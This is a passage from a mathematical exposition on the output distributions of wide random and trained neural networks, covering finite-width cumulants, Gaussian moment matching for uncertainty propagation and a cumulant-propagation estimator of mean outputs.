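Tanh networks with weights of variance 1/n and no biases vary less between initialisations than ReLU networks. Their preactivation variance decays like 1/(2ℓ), so the units soon operate in the nearly linear part of tanh, and each layer adds about 2/n to the ratio κ/V², as in a linear network. But networks with an above-average scale also saturate more, which brings their scale closer to the average. At layer ℓ, this multiplies the inherited ratio by about 1 − 2/ℓ. Together, the two effects give κ/V² = 2ℓ/(3n), as Hanin proves. At width 256 and depth 32, the ratio is 0.08, compared with 0.86 for ReLU.

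Sho Yaida first obtained the recursion in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019), using the methods and standard of rigour of theoretical physics. Daniel Roberts, Yaida and Hanin extended the approach in their book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), which also computes the 1/n correction to the covariance and the changes that training causes. Hanin's article then supplied proofs and bounded the cumulants of every order. Odd cumulants are zero, the fourth is of order 1/n, the sixth of order 1/n² and the eighth of order 1/n³.

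To leading order, the recursion for each cumulant involves only cumulants of the same or lower order, so the recursions can be solved in sequence. But a term of order 1/nᵏ often grows like Lᵏ, so when L/n is not small, all the terms are of similar size and the expansion stops being useful. Hanin conjectures that in this regime the output of every critical network at one input has a limiting distribution that depends only on L/n and the activation function. The log-normal result confirms this for ReLU and related activations.

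### Two inputs to the same network

So far the scale S applies to a single input. Determining whether a draw that amplifies one input also amplifies another requires a recursion for several inputs. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (Nica and Ortmann, 2026) provides one for general activation functions.

For ReLU it takes a simple form. Let c be the correlation between the two inputs' preactivations in a given layer, as the correlation map predicts it. To leading order, that layer adds

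(1/n) ( 4 E[max(a, 0)² max(b, 0)²] − 1 )

to the covariance between the two values of q, where a and b are standard Gaussians with correlation c. The bracket is 0 for uncorrelated preactivations and 5 for identical ones. Two unrelated inputs start at c = 0, and the correlation rises with each layer. Adding up the contributions gives a covariance of about 18/n after 8 layers and 126/n after 32, while the variance for a single input is 40/n and 160/n. The scales of two unrelated inputs thus have a correlation of about 0.45 at depth 8 and 0.79 at depth 32. (These sums follow from the paper's recursion but do not appear in it.)

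In a deep network, most of the variation in scale is common to all inputs, so some draws of the weights produce large outputs for every input while others produce small ones. The constant m discussed earlier, which a deep ReLU network adds to its output for every input, therefore has a distribution across finite-width networks with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

A first-order calculation can miss such an effect. For two perpendicular inputs to a linear network, for example, the recursion gives zero covariance between the two scales. Nica and Ortmann solve this case exactly and find a positive covariance of order L²/n². With inputs of mean square 1 and n = L = 32, their formula gives a covariance of 1.56, compared with a variance of 5.96 for each input.

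### Gradient moments by counting paths

The input gradient, which governs stability under small perturbations, also varies between draws. For ReLU networks, Bahri and colleagues show how to compute its moments by counting paths through the network.

The derivative of one output y with respect to one input entry x_p is a sum over paths from x_p to y. Each path passes through one unit in each hidden layer, so there are nᴸ paths. A path contributes the product of its L + 1 weights if all its units are on, and zero otherwise. At a single non-zero input, the symmetry of the weights makes the units turn on or off like independent fair coin flips. The network then has the same output distribution as a linear network in which each hidden unit is deleted with probability ½.

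To find the second moment, multiply the sum over paths by itself. Products of two different paths average to zero, because at least one weight appears only once. The nᴸ products of a path with itself remain, and each has an expected value of (2/n)ᴸ⁺¹ (½)ᴸ. Therefore

E[(∂y/∂x_p)²] = nᴸ (2/n)ᴸ⁺¹ (½)ᴸ = 2/n.

Summing over the n input entries gives 2 at every depth, in agreement with the earlier argument about perturbations.

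The fourth moment involves four paths at a time. Every weight must now appear an even number of times, so the four paths travel from layer to layer as two pairs. In most layers the pairs pass through different units. With probability 1/n they meet in the same unit, which changes the count in two ways. Only one unit has to be on instead of two, which doubles the contribution, and the four paths can leave the unit in any of three pairings, which triples it. A meeting therefore multiplies the contribution by 6, and the average factor per layer is

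(1 − 1/n) × 1 + (1/n) × 6 = 1 + 5/n.

The paths can also leave the input in three pairings, so

E[(∂y/∂x_p)⁴] = 3 (2/n)² (1 + 5/n)ᴸ = (12/n²)(1 + 5/n)ᴸ.

If the pairs meet in two successive layers, all four paths share the weight in between. The three pairings then coincide, but the fourth moment of a Gaussian weight is three times its squared variance, which supplies the missing factor of 3. Other weight distributions change the result only by a relative amount of order L/n². In a linear network no unit is off, so a meeting multiplies the contribution by 3 and the factor per layer is 1 + 2/n.

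If the derivative were Gaussian, its fourth moment would be 3 times the square of its second moment. For ReLU networks of depth 32, the ratio is 5.6 at width 256 and 312 at width 32.

This result qualifies the claim that He initialisation prevents gradients from vanishing or exploding. The average squared gradient neither grows nor shrinks with depth, but across initialisations the scale of a network's gradient follows the same approximately log-normal distribution as the scale of its activations. When L/n is large, the gradient has nearly vanished in a typical network and exploded in a few. Making the layers wider fixes this, but changing the weight variance does not, because it rescales every draw by the same factor.

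A variation in overall scale need not harm training, because one could in principle adjust the learning rate (the size of each training step) to suit the network. Hanin therefore studies differences between weights within the same network. If some weights have much larger gradients than others in the same layer, a single learning rate will be too large for the first group or too small for the second. For critical tanh-like networks, Hanin takes the variance of the squared gradients across the first layer's weights, averages it over draws and divides it by the squared mean. To leading order, the result is a constant times

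1 + 8L/(3n).

The constant depends on the input and the activation function. Earlier work had likewise concluded that, for ReLU, the gradients become unstable in this sense exactly when L/n is large.

Very small values of L/n are also a problem, because the network then approaches the infinite-width regime, where it cannot learn features. Bahri and colleagues report that, when L/n is small, the change in a network's linear approximation after one training step is also proportional to L/n. A larger ratio therefore makes initialisations less reliable but allows the network to learn features.

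### How good the Gaussian approximation is

Cumulants measure particular deviations, but someone using the Gaussian approximation may want a bound on the error in any probability it predicts. Apollonio, De Canditiis and colleagues (2023), in *Normal Approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks*, prove explicit bounds of this kind for deep networks. One limits the convex distance, the largest error in the probability that the outputs fall in any convex region, such as a ball or a box. Another limits the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

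A bound on the second distance implies one on the first, but only through a square root, which would halve the exponent in the rate of convergence. Apollonio and colleagues avoid this loss by bounding the convex distance directly. They use Stein's method, which measures how far a distribution is from satisfying Stein's identity, which only a Gaussian satisfies.

The strictest common measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest error in the probability of any event. By this measure, the Gaussian approximation has an error of order 1/n at fixed depth. According to Nica and Ortmann, Favaro and colleagues proved this for one dimension, and later work extended the result to any number of dimensions and showed that the rate is the best possible.

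The 1/n comes from the random scale S. The true distribution is an average of Gaussians with different variances S. If we expand this average around the mean of S, the first-order term vanishes and the second-order term is proportional to Var(S), which is of order 1/n.

Nica and Ortmann keep that second-order term. They call the resulting distribution para-Gaussian, and for a single output of unit variance its density is

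(1/√(2π)) e^(−y²/2) [ 1 + (κ₄/24) He₄(y) ],

where κ₄ is the fourth cumulant and He₄ is the fourth Hermite polynomial. For a ReLU network of width 100 and depth 8, κ₄ is 1.43. The corrected density is then 18% higher than the Gaussian at zero and 30% lower at two standard deviations, and it exceeds the Gaussian again beyond about 2.3. In simulations of this network with 2²⁴ samples, the corrected curve followed the true distribution more closely than the Gaussian did.

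Lu had already used such a correction, a standard technique called an Edgeworth expansion. Under the new theorem, the total variation error falls from order 1/n to order 1/n² for any fixed depth and any fixed number of inputs and outputs. The theorem requires a mild smoothness condition on the activation function, which ReLU meets, and excludes inputs whose outputs become perfectly dependent in the infinite-width limit. A 2026 paper by Celli uses a similar expansion to prove the same rate, and faster rates when the expansion includes more terms. Nica and Ortmann add a practical way to compute the correction, a recursion that gives the required covariances and fourth cumulants layer by layer.

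The correction also describes the dependence between outputs. It multiplies the joint density of two outputs y₁ and y₂ for the same input, relative to independent outputs, by about

1 + (κ/4)(y₁² − 1)(y₂² − 1), with κ = (1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1.

At width 64 and depth 4, κ is 0.35. Compared with independent outputs, two outputs are then about 1.8 times as likely to both lie two standard deviations from zero, and about 26% less likely to have one at two standard deviations and the other at zero.

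The guarantee holds as n grows at fixed depth, but the formula becomes less accurate when L/n is no longer small. The para-Gaussian density becomes negative in places once κ₄ exceeds 4, because He₄ has a minimum of −6. This happens in ReLU networks with 44 or more layers at width 256, and with 6 or more at width 32. For a single input to a deep and narrow ReLU network, the product of independent factors R still gives the exact distribution. Several inputs are harder to handle because the angles between them also become random.

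## Deep networks with fixed weights: treating every layer as Gaussian

Averages over weights describe how networks of a given shape typically behave. To find the mean and covariance of one particular network's output, we fix its weights and average over inputs, but the exact formulas only work for one hidden layer. For deeper networks, the usual approach is to treat the preactivations of every later layer as Gaussian too, so that the same formulas apply. This method is called Gaussian moment matching or covariance propagation.

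The input can have any Gaussian distribution. If it is a standard Gaussian, the output covariance describes how much the network's output varies over inputs in general. A narrow Gaussian centred on one image or measurement represents noise in that input, and the output covariance then measures how stable the output is under that noise. Most published tests use a narrow Gaussian.

### The algorithm

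Start with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the input, and repeat three steps for each hidden layer:

1. Pass both through the layer's weights and biases. The preactivations have mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ.
2. Treat the preactivations as jointly Gaussian, and apply the one-unit and two-unit formulas for a single hidden layer. These give the mean and covariance of the activations.
3. Discard everything else about the activations, and use their mean and covariance as the new μ and Σ.

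The final matrix then turns the last μ and Σ into the mean and covariance of the output.

The first hidden layer involves no approximation, and the means and covariances of the second layer's preactivations are still exact. Error first arises when we apply the Gaussian formulas to these preactivations, which are not Gaussian.

A chain of two units shows how large the error can be. Let x be a standard Gaussian, let the first unit output a = max(x, 0), and let the second output max(a − 1, 0). The second output is nonzero only when x exceeds 1, so it equals max(x − 1, 0), which has mean 0.083 and variance 0.068. Moment matching replaces a with a Gaussian of mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The formulas then give a mean of 0.046, which is almost half too small, and a variance of 0.022, which is two thirds too small. The error arises because a has a longer upper tail than the Gaussian, and only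 values of a above 1 produce a nonzero output from the second unit.

Each preactivation in a wide network is a sum of many activations, so by the central limit theorem it should be closer to Gaussian than in a narrow one. Wright and colleagues call this a loose justification and list a theory of when the approximation holds as an open question. Width alone is not enough, because in a network with three inputs, for example, every unit is a function of the same three numbers. The units in a layer therefore depend strongly on one another, and their sum can be far from Gaussian however many there are.

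A second justification for moment matching does not depend on width. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. Among all Gaussians, the one with the same mean and covariance as the true distribution has the smallest KL divergence from it. Moment matching therefore gives the best Gaussian approximation at each layer by this measure, given the approximations at earlier layers, but even the best Gaussian may be a poor approximation.

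The method also covers residual layers, which add a linear function of their input to the activations. The output covariance then includes the covariance between activations and inputs. By Stein's identity, Cov(φ(a), b) = Cov(a, b) E[φ′(a)], so we can compute this from Cov(a, b) and the average slope of each unit. Kuang and Lin were the first to treat this case exactly, and they extend it to connections that skip several layers by carrying a copy of the earlier activations through the layers in between.

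### What it costs

For each layer of width n, moment matching computes WΣWᵀ with two products of n-by-n matrices, while a run of the network takes one product of a matrix and a vector. Moment matching therefore takes about as much computation as 2n runs, or 512 runs at width 256, plus the computation needed to evaluate the two-unit formula for every pair of units.

Kuang and Lin timed moment matching on GELU networks with residual connections. It took 88 milliseconds on a network with 5 hidden layers of 400 units and 24 milliseconds on one with 20 layers of 100 units. Running the same networks on 65,536 quasi-random inputs took 1.79 and 0.88 seconds, or 20 and 37 times as long, but these ratios depend on the number of samples. In the time moment matching took, the networks could have processed roughly 3,200 and 1,800 inputs. For a roughly Gaussian output, that many independent samples would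 give the variance to within about 3%, so moment matching is more accurate for the same running time only if its own error is smaller than that.

With N Monte Carlo samples, the variance-normalised error in the mean of an output is 1/N in any input dimension. Kuang and Lin write that the computation needed for Monte Carlo sampling grows exponentially with the input dimension, but this does not hold for the mean.

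### Three cheaper methods and their failures

Several older methods avoid the two-unit formula. The table compares their costs for a network with d inputs and width n.

| Method | What it uses | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linearisation | The network's slope at the mean input | One run, plus one backward pass per output |
| Unscented transform | The network's values at selected inputs | 2d + 1 runs |
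| Variances only | The mean and variance of each unit | 2 runs |
| Moment matching | The mean and full covariance of each layer | 2n runs |

Linearisation replaces the network f by its tangent at the mean input. The output then has mean f(μ) and covariance JΣJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian at μ. This works if the network is nearly linear over the range of the noise. Kuang and Lin give the network y = sin x as an example where it fails. If x has mean 0 and variance σ², linearisation gives an output variance of σ², but the true variance is (1 − e^(−2σ²))/2, which never exceeds ½. At σ = 1 the two values are 1 and 0.43, and at σ = 3 they are 9 and 0.5.

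The unscented transform comes from Kalman filtering, the standard method for tracking a moving system from noisy measurements. It replaces the input distribution with 2d + 1 weighted points that have the same mean and covariance, runs the network on each, and takes the weighted mean and covariance of the outputs. For one standard Gaussian input, the points are −α, 0 and α for some α. Kuang and Lin's counterexample is y = sin(πx/α), which is zero at all three points, so the method gives a variance of zero. With α = 1, the true variance is almost exactly ½. The version common in current software places its points very close to the mean, which makes it behave much like linearisation.

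The third method, from *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018), keeps the variances and ignores the covariances. It is meant to handle uncertainty with few changes to an existing network. Each unit has a mean and a variance, and a linear layer combines the variances using its squared weights. The only new parameter is the variance of the input noise. The resulting variance can be far too small, as in the earlier example of many units copying the same input.

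How much the missing covariances matter in a random network depends on the number of inputs. Suppose that a linear layer with random weights feeds d independent inputs into many hidden units, and a second random layer sums these into one output. For given second-layer weights, the true output variance is a sum of d squared independent Gaussians, so it differs between networks by a typical fraction of √(2/d). The estimate from variances alone is nearly the same for every such network. Its typical error is therefore about 9% with 256 inputs but 82% with three. (This estimate follows from the Gaussian moment formulas and is not a published result.)

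Moment matching gives the right mean and variance in all three counterexamples, since none has more than one hidden layer. Kuang and Lin show that it fails on a network with two layers of step functions. The first layer outputs 2 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs α if the first layer's output exceeds 3, which never happens, so the true output is always 0. But the first layer's output has mean 1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian with these moments exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%. Moment matching therefore gives a mean of 0.023α and a standard deviation of 0.15α, which both grow without limit as α increases.

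No efficient method is likely to avoid such failures entirely. A network of step functions can evaluate a logical formula on the signs of its inputs, and its mean output is then the fraction of sign patterns that satisfy the formula. Nobody expects to find an efficient general method for counting these patterns.

### The error when the noise is small

Kuang and Lin prove that moment matching is more accurate than linearisation when the input noise is small. Let the input be μ + ξ/λ, where ξ is a Gaussian of fixed covariance and λ is large. If the activation function has bounded derivatives of orders one to four, the error of moment matching is of order λ⁻⁴, while the error of linearisation is generally of order λ⁻².

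The theorem measures error by a smooth distance between distributions. This distance is the largest possible difference between the average of a test function h under the true distribution and its average under the approximation, where the first four derivatives of h never exceed 1 in size. The distance is at least as large as the error in the mean, because h(y) = y meets this condition. The theorem does not directly bound errors in the probability of exceeding a threshold, since that would require a function that jumps from 0 to 1.

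The proof for one layer compares the true output Y with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, by expanding h in a Taylor series around that mean:

- The constant terms cancel, the linear terms cancel because the means agree, and the quadratic terms cancel because the covariances agree.
- The cubic term depends on the third central moment of Y, which is zero for the Gaussian. To leading order, Y minus its mean is a linear function of the noise, of size 1/λ. The cube of this part has size λ⁻³, but its average is zero because the noise is symmetric. The first contribution that survives combines two linear factors with one quadratic factor, which gives λ⁻¹ · λ⁻¹ · λ⁻² = λ⁻⁴.
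- The remainder is of fourth order in Y minus its mean, and so also of size λ⁻⁴.

Linearisation gets the mean wrong at first order in the input variance, because it estimates the mean as f(μ) and ignores the curvature of f. For y = sin x with an input mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives a mean of 0.8415, while the true value is 0.8373. The difference is about ½ × 0.1² × sin 1.

To extend the result to many layers, let Δₖ be the distance between the true and the approximate distribution after layer k. Passing both distributions through the next layer can increase the distance by at most some factor C, which depends on the weights and the activation function. Replacing the result with a Gaussian adds a new error E. Therefore

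Δₖ ≤ Cₖ Δₖ₋₁ + Eₖ.

Each Eₖ is of order λ⁻⁴, so the total is too, for any fixed network.

The bound is much less informative about the error's size than about its rate. C can grow like the fourth power of the largest factor by which the layer's matrix stretches any vector. For a wide square matrix with He initialisation, this factor is about 2.8, and its fourth power is 64. Over 20 layers, the bound could then exceed the error of a single layer by more than 30 orders of magnitude. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU and step functions, which are not smooth enough, or inputs as widely spread as a standard Gaussian.

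Kuang and Lin checked the rate on a 20-layer sine network with three inputs, reducing the input variance from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸. The error, measured by KL divergence, fell in proportion to the square of the input variance for moment matching, but only in proportion to the variance itself for linearisation.

### Tests on random and Bayesian networks

To test the methods outside the range of the theorem, Kuang and Lin built 36 kinds of network with three inputs and one output. Half had 5 hidden layers of 400 units and half had 20 layers of 100. The networks used five activation functions, with and without residual connections. Kuang and Lin left some networks with their random initial weights and trained others to fit ten random data points. They drew one network of each kind and gave it Gaussian inputs with a variance of 0.01, 1 or 100, which makes 108 cases. They estimated the true mean and variance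 from twenty sets of 65,536 quasi-random samples.

They scored each method by the KL divergence between a Gaussian with the true mean and variance and the Gaussian the method produced. At the largest input variance, the divergence was larger than that of moment matching by a median factor of about 33 for the older unscented transform, 340 for linearisation and 2,000 for the newer unscented transform. At the smallest input variance, where linearisation should do best, moment matching beat it in all 32 cases with a finite result. The number of cases without a finite result equals the number of networks with step functions. Linearisation gives these networks zero output variance because a step function has slope zero almost everywhere.

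These ratios look larger than the corresponding errors in the mean and variance. For small errors, the KL divergence between two Gaussians is about

½ (error in mean / standard deviation)² + ¼ (relative error in variance)²,

so a ratio of 33 in divergence corresponds to a ratio of about 6 in error, and 340 to about 18. A ratio also leaves open how accurate the better method is. With only three inputs, the networks are a severe test of the Gaussian assumption, and the method that ignores covariances often gave too small a variance, as the counterexample predicts.

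Kuang and Lin's second test concerns Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Here the input is fixed and the weights are random, so the average is over weights. But the weight distribution comes from training, unlike that of the random initial weights in the previous sections. One can compute each prediction's mean and variance by sampling weights or by moment matching.

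Earlier comparisons judged such methods by how well the trained network predicts new data, which is a weak test of the formulas because training can compensate for a wrong one. In an example from Kuang and Lin, a model has to produce a variance of σ² by scaling a standard Gaussian by a factor a. If the formula wrongly gives the variance as 2a, training sets a to σ²/2, and the formula still outputs σ². Wright and colleagues trained networks on nine data sets, once with their covariance series and once with the cruder 2019 approximation by Anqi Wu and colleagues, and the average log-likelihoods on test data differed by at most 0.08.

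Kuang and Lin therefore trained their networks by sampling and compared the formulas only after training. The networks had one hidden layer of GELU units, and they computed the reference values from a million draws of the weights per test input. On the two data sets they highlight, about Parkinson's disease and concrete strength, the series of Wright and colleagues became more accurate with each additional term, up to five. The exact formula was more accurate still, and they report an overall improvement of an order of magnitude in KL divergence. Some error remains even with one hidden layer, because the product of a random weight and a random activation is not Gaussian.

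### Input noise in trained networks

In *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018) made an early attempt to predict how input noise affects image classifiers. They pick one ReLU layer of a deep network and linearise everything before and after it, which leaves a network with one hidden layer, for which they could use exact formulas. On LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the predicted mean was within 17% of the sampled mean for eight of the ten class scores. The predicted variances were between 1.6 and 2.7 times the sampled ones. Their variance formula assumed zero-mean preactivations, which a real image does not produce.

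Their most striking result is for AlexNet, a larger image classifier. They added a fixed pattern, designed to mislead classifiers on most images, to 50,000 photographs. The pattern changed AlexNet's answer for 38.70% of them, and the formula for the mean predicted 38.62%. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the random noise in the test was tiny and they linearised the network at the altered image, where the linearised and original networks agree by construction.

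Alfadly and colleagues used a variance formula for general means to reduce the average relative error in LeNet's output variance from about 20% to between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the noise level. Except at the lowest noise level, the error grew with the noise, as expected of a method that relies on linearisation.

Propagating the full covariance through every layer works much better. Wright and colleagues tested this on random ReLU networks with 100 inputs and 100 units per layer, and on a variant of LeNet trained on handwritten digits. They repeated each test 200 times with different Gaussian noise, using 75,000 samples each time as the reference. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, across repetitions, of the ratio of sampled to predicted variance.

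| Network | Moment matching | Linearising around one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 4 layers | 1.010 ± 0.011 | 1.155 ± 0.311 |
| Random, 8 layers | 1.016 ± 0.017 | 1.067 ± 0.419 |
| Trained on digits (range over ten outputs) | 1.001 to 1.009 | 1.38 to 1.73 |

With 75,000 samples, the sampled variance of a Gaussian output has an error of about 0.5%, which accounts for much of the 0.5% to 0.9% spread across individual outputs of the trained network. The average ratios of sampled to predicted variance are more informative. They are all slightly above 1, so moment matching underestimates the variance, by 1% to 2% in the random networks and by less than 1% in the trained one. At this width, sampling with the same amount of compute would have a typical error of several per cent.

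The Gaussian approximation was at least as accurate for the trained network as for the random ones, even though training creates dependencies between weights that could make it less accurate. But the trained network was small and the noise was centred on a real image, so the result does not show that the method would work as well for much deeper networks or for inputs spread over the whole space.

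Recent work has taken two directions. Thompson and McCrory keep to one hidden layer, where the formulas are exact, and suggest that such calculations could show which uncertain inputs contribute most to the uncertainty of a prediction. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) goes beyond the mean and covariance by linearising leaky ReLUs to derive an approximate formula for the probability density of each output. It then joins these densities with a Gaussian copula, which reproduces the correlations between outputs while letting each output keep its non-Gaussian shape.

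### From a covariance to a judgement of stability

For a classifier, the useful quantity is usually the difference between two class scores. Suppose the correct class leads a competitor by 2 on average, and noise gives each score a variance of 1. If the scores are uncorrelated, their difference has a variance of 2, and a Gaussian with these moments falls below zero with probability 7.9%. If their correlation is 0.8, the variance of the difference is only 0.4 and the probability is 0.08%. A method that ignores covariances would give the same error probability in both cases, because the individual variances are the same. Kuang and Lin suggest moment matching for estimating such error probabilities.

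The 0.08% figure assumes that the tail is Gaussian, but the mean and covariance do not determine the tail's shape. Without any assumption about the shape, a variance of 0.4 and a lead of 2 guarantee only that the probability is at most 0.4/(0.4 + 2²), or about 9%. A small error in the variance therefore does not show that the estimated probability of a rare failure is accurate.

The distribution may also have several peaks. Noise near a decision boundary can push a unit into one of two states, so the output is close to +1 half the time and close to −1 otherwise. The output then has mean 0 and variance 1 but is never near 0. Gast and Roth point out that the matched Gaussian then spreads over all the peaks. One remedy is to propagate a mixture of Gaussians, which *Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs* (2023) attributes to Monchot and colleagues.

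A covariance also describes typical noise, but a deliberately chosen perturbation of the same size can be harmful even when typical noise is harmless. If each of the n inputs to a linear output w·x has independent noise of standard deviation σ, the output has standard deviation σ|w|. The noise vector has length about σ√n, and a perturbation of that length along w changes the output by σ√n|w|. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, this is 28 times the typical change. Bibi and colleagues used their formula for the mean to search for such perturbations. For some images, they found noise that changed AlexNet's answer while affecting only 2% of the pixels.

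## Beyond the Gaussian approximation: the 2026 estimator for wide random networks

Moment matching keeps only the mean and covariance of each layer's activations. The higher cumulants are small in a wide random network, but ignoring them leaves an error that extra computation cannot remove, whereas a sampling estimate improves with more samples. The estimator that Wu and colleagues published in May 2026 can reduce this error because it also carries third, fourth and higher cumulants from layer to layer. It estimates the mean output from the weights alone.

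### Cumulant propagation before 2026

The general method, cumulant propagation, comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), a paper about making best guesses in mathematics when no proof is available. The paper starts from the default that someone who knows of no connection between X and Y should estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y], and revise the estimate if they find a connection.

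Christiano and colleagues tried the idea on arithmetic circuits, calculations built from additions and multiplications, with independent standard Gaussians as inputs. Tracking only the means and applying the default at every multiplication gives poor results. For a standard Gaussian z, it estimates E[z²] as 0 instead of 1. Also tracking covariances fixes this example, since the mean of a product ab is exactly E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b). But the covariance of ab with a third quantity depends on how all three vary together, so the method needs another default. They treat the three as jointly Gaussian, which sets their third cumulant to zero.

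The general rule is to compute cumulants up to some order and set every untracked cumulant to zero. If two variables are independent, every cumulant that mixes them is zero, so the rule extends the original default from pairs to larger groups.

The rule can give impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the calculation tracks Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9 but sets Cov(X, Z) to zero because it doesn't track it. Its estimate of E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square is never negative. Tracking every covariance removes this failure, but a similar one can occur with higher moments. Christiano and colleagues left that problem open. They wrote that using higher cumulants improved their estimates in practice, but they reported no experiments.

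ARC describes the 2026 algorithm as a version of this older method with new details, which its researchers found only after they set out to beat random sampling.

### The matrix step and the activation step

Like moment matching, the algorithm alternates between two steps. The matrix step is exact. Cumulants are linear in each of their arguments, so if Z = WX, then

κ(Zₐ, Z_b, Z_c) = Σᵢⱼₖ Wₐᵢ W_bⱼ W_cₖ κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ),

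and likewise for every other order. The third cumulants of a layer form an array of n³ numbers, and multiplying the matrix into one index at a time takes about n⁴ operations. For cumulants of order r, the cost is of order nʳ⁺¹.

The activation step has to turn the cumulants of the preactivations Z₁, …, Zᵣ into those of φ(Z₁), …, φ(Zᵣ). Wu and colleagues use a sum over diagrams. To draw a diagram, represent each unit v by a circle containing kᵥ dots, then divide all the dots into groups. Each group contributes the cumulant of the preactivations its dots belong to, and each circle contributes c(v)/kᵥ!, where c(v) is the unit's Hermite coefficient of degree kᵥ. The formula is

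κ(φ(Z₁), …, φ(Zᵣ)) = Σ over k₁, …, kᵣ of [ ∏ᵥ c(v)/kᵥ! ] × [ Σ over diagrams of ∏ κ(group) ].

A diagram counts if it meets two conditions. Its groups must connect all the circles, because a cumulant measures only what the variables have in common. Also, no group of one or two dots may lie inside a single circle, because such a group would represent the mean or variance of one unit, which the Hermite coefficients already account for.

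For two jointly Gaussian units, all cumulants beyond the second are zero, so every group has two dots, one from each circle. Both circles then have the same number of dots, k, and there are k! ways to pair them. This gives the covariance series used earlier.

With a single unit, every group must have at least three dots, and the formula gives a correction to the mean:

E[φ(Z)] = c₀ + c₃κ₃/6 + c₄κ₄/24 + …

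Here c₀ is the Gaussian answer, and κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of Z.

We can apply this correction to the chain of two units from the previous section, where a = max(x, 0) feeds into max(a − 1, 0). The true mean is 0.083, and moment matching gave 0.046. The third cumulant of a is 0.326 and c₃ is 0.709, so the first correction is 0.709 × 0.326/6 = 0.039, which raises the estimate to 0.085. The close agreement is partly luck, because the fourth cumulant would add another 0.001 and a later term containing κ₃² would subtract 0.011.

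For non-polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues do not expect the full series to converge at any fixed width. They rely on the weaker property that a fixed number of terms should become more accurate as the width grows.

### Which terms are large

Where to cut the series depends on the typical size of each cumulant. Wu and colleagues find these sizes by averaging over the weights, although the algorithm itself works with one fixed set of weights.

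Let M be the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, so that WMWᵀ is the covariance matrix of the next preactivations. The sum of the squared entries of WMWᵀ contains products of four weights. Isserlis's theorem gives three pairings for each product, and the expected sum is

(4/n²) ( n tr(M)² + n‖M‖² + n²‖M‖² ),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. In a wide network, tr(M) and ‖M‖² are both of order n, so the first and last terms are of order n and the middle one is negligible. The first term comes from the n variances, which are therefore of order 1. The last comes from the roughly n² covariances, whose squares must be of order 1/n.

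The same kind of counting works for cumulants of any order:

| Cumulant of the preactivations | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Variance | 1 |
| Covariance of two different units | 1/√n |
| Third cumulant | 1/n |
| Fourth cumulant, each unit appearing an even number of times | 1/n |
| Any other fourth cumulant | 1/n^(3/2) |

The size of a diagram's contribution is the product of the sizes of its groups. An algorithm of order K keeps every diagram whose contribution is at least n^(−(K−1)/2) and drops the rest, which contribute n^(−K/2) or less, so the mean squared error should be of order 1/nᴷ.

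### Repeated units and the two repairs

This plan fails if applied directly when the same unit appears more than once in a cumulant. The earlier covariance series can safely be truncated for pairs of different units, but not for the variance of a single unit, which stays of order 1 at any width. For a ReLU with a standard Gaussian preactivation, keeping only one term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, and this error does not shrink as the layer gets wider.

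The first repair is to expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. The variance of φ(Z) is E[φ(Z)²] − E[φ(Z)]². If we treat φ² as another activation function, its Hermite coefficient of degree 0 is E[φ(Z)²], which includes the whole infinite series at once. For a third cumulant with one repeated unit, write φᵢ for φ(Zᵢ). Then

κ(φᵢ, φᵢ, φⱼ) = Cov(φᵢ², φⱼ) − 2 E[φᵢ] Cov(φᵢ, φⱼ).

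Both covariances on the right involve two different units, so truncating their series is safe. Wu and colleagues call cumulants of powers, such as Cov(φᵢ², φⱼ), power cumulants. For ReLU, the Hermite coefficients of every power have explicit formulas.

The second repair applies when K is odd. As the table shows, a fourth cumulant in which the units pair up is as large as a third cumulant, so an algorithm that stops at order 3 would discard terms as large as those it keeps. Tracking all the fourth cumulants would take a lot of computation, but a single number is enough. For example, when K = 1, the missing terms are variances. If we ignore covariances, the next layer's preactivation i has variance Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ² Var(Xⱼ). Because the many squared weights are random, this sum depends, to leading order, only on the average of the variances. For K = 3, the corresponding number is the sum of κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ,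 Xⱼ, Xⱼ) over all i and j, which Wu and colleagues call the full trace.

In experiments on networks with 4 hidden layers, when both repairs were removed, the error at each K no longer fell as the width increased, and the method could not compete with sampling. With the repairs, the error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ at large widths, as the analysis predicts.

### The algorithms for K = 1 and K = 2

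For K = 1, the algorithm tracks the mean μᵢ of each unit and one average variance v. It starts with μ = 0 and v = 1, and each hidden layer takes three steps:

1. Replace μ by Wμ, and give preactivation i the variance σᵢ² = v Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².
2. Compute the mean and variance of φ(Y) for a Gaussian Y with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². For ReLU, these are the one-unit formulas given earlier.
3. Use the new means as μ and the average of the new variances as v.

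For K = 2, the algorithm is moment matching with only the first term of the covariance series. At each activation step, it computes the means and variances exactly, as for K = 1, and multiplies each covariance Σᵢⱼ between different units by cᵢcⱼ, where cᵢ is unit i's degree-1 Hermite coefficient. For ReLU, cᵢ = Φ(μᵢ/√Σᵢᵢ).

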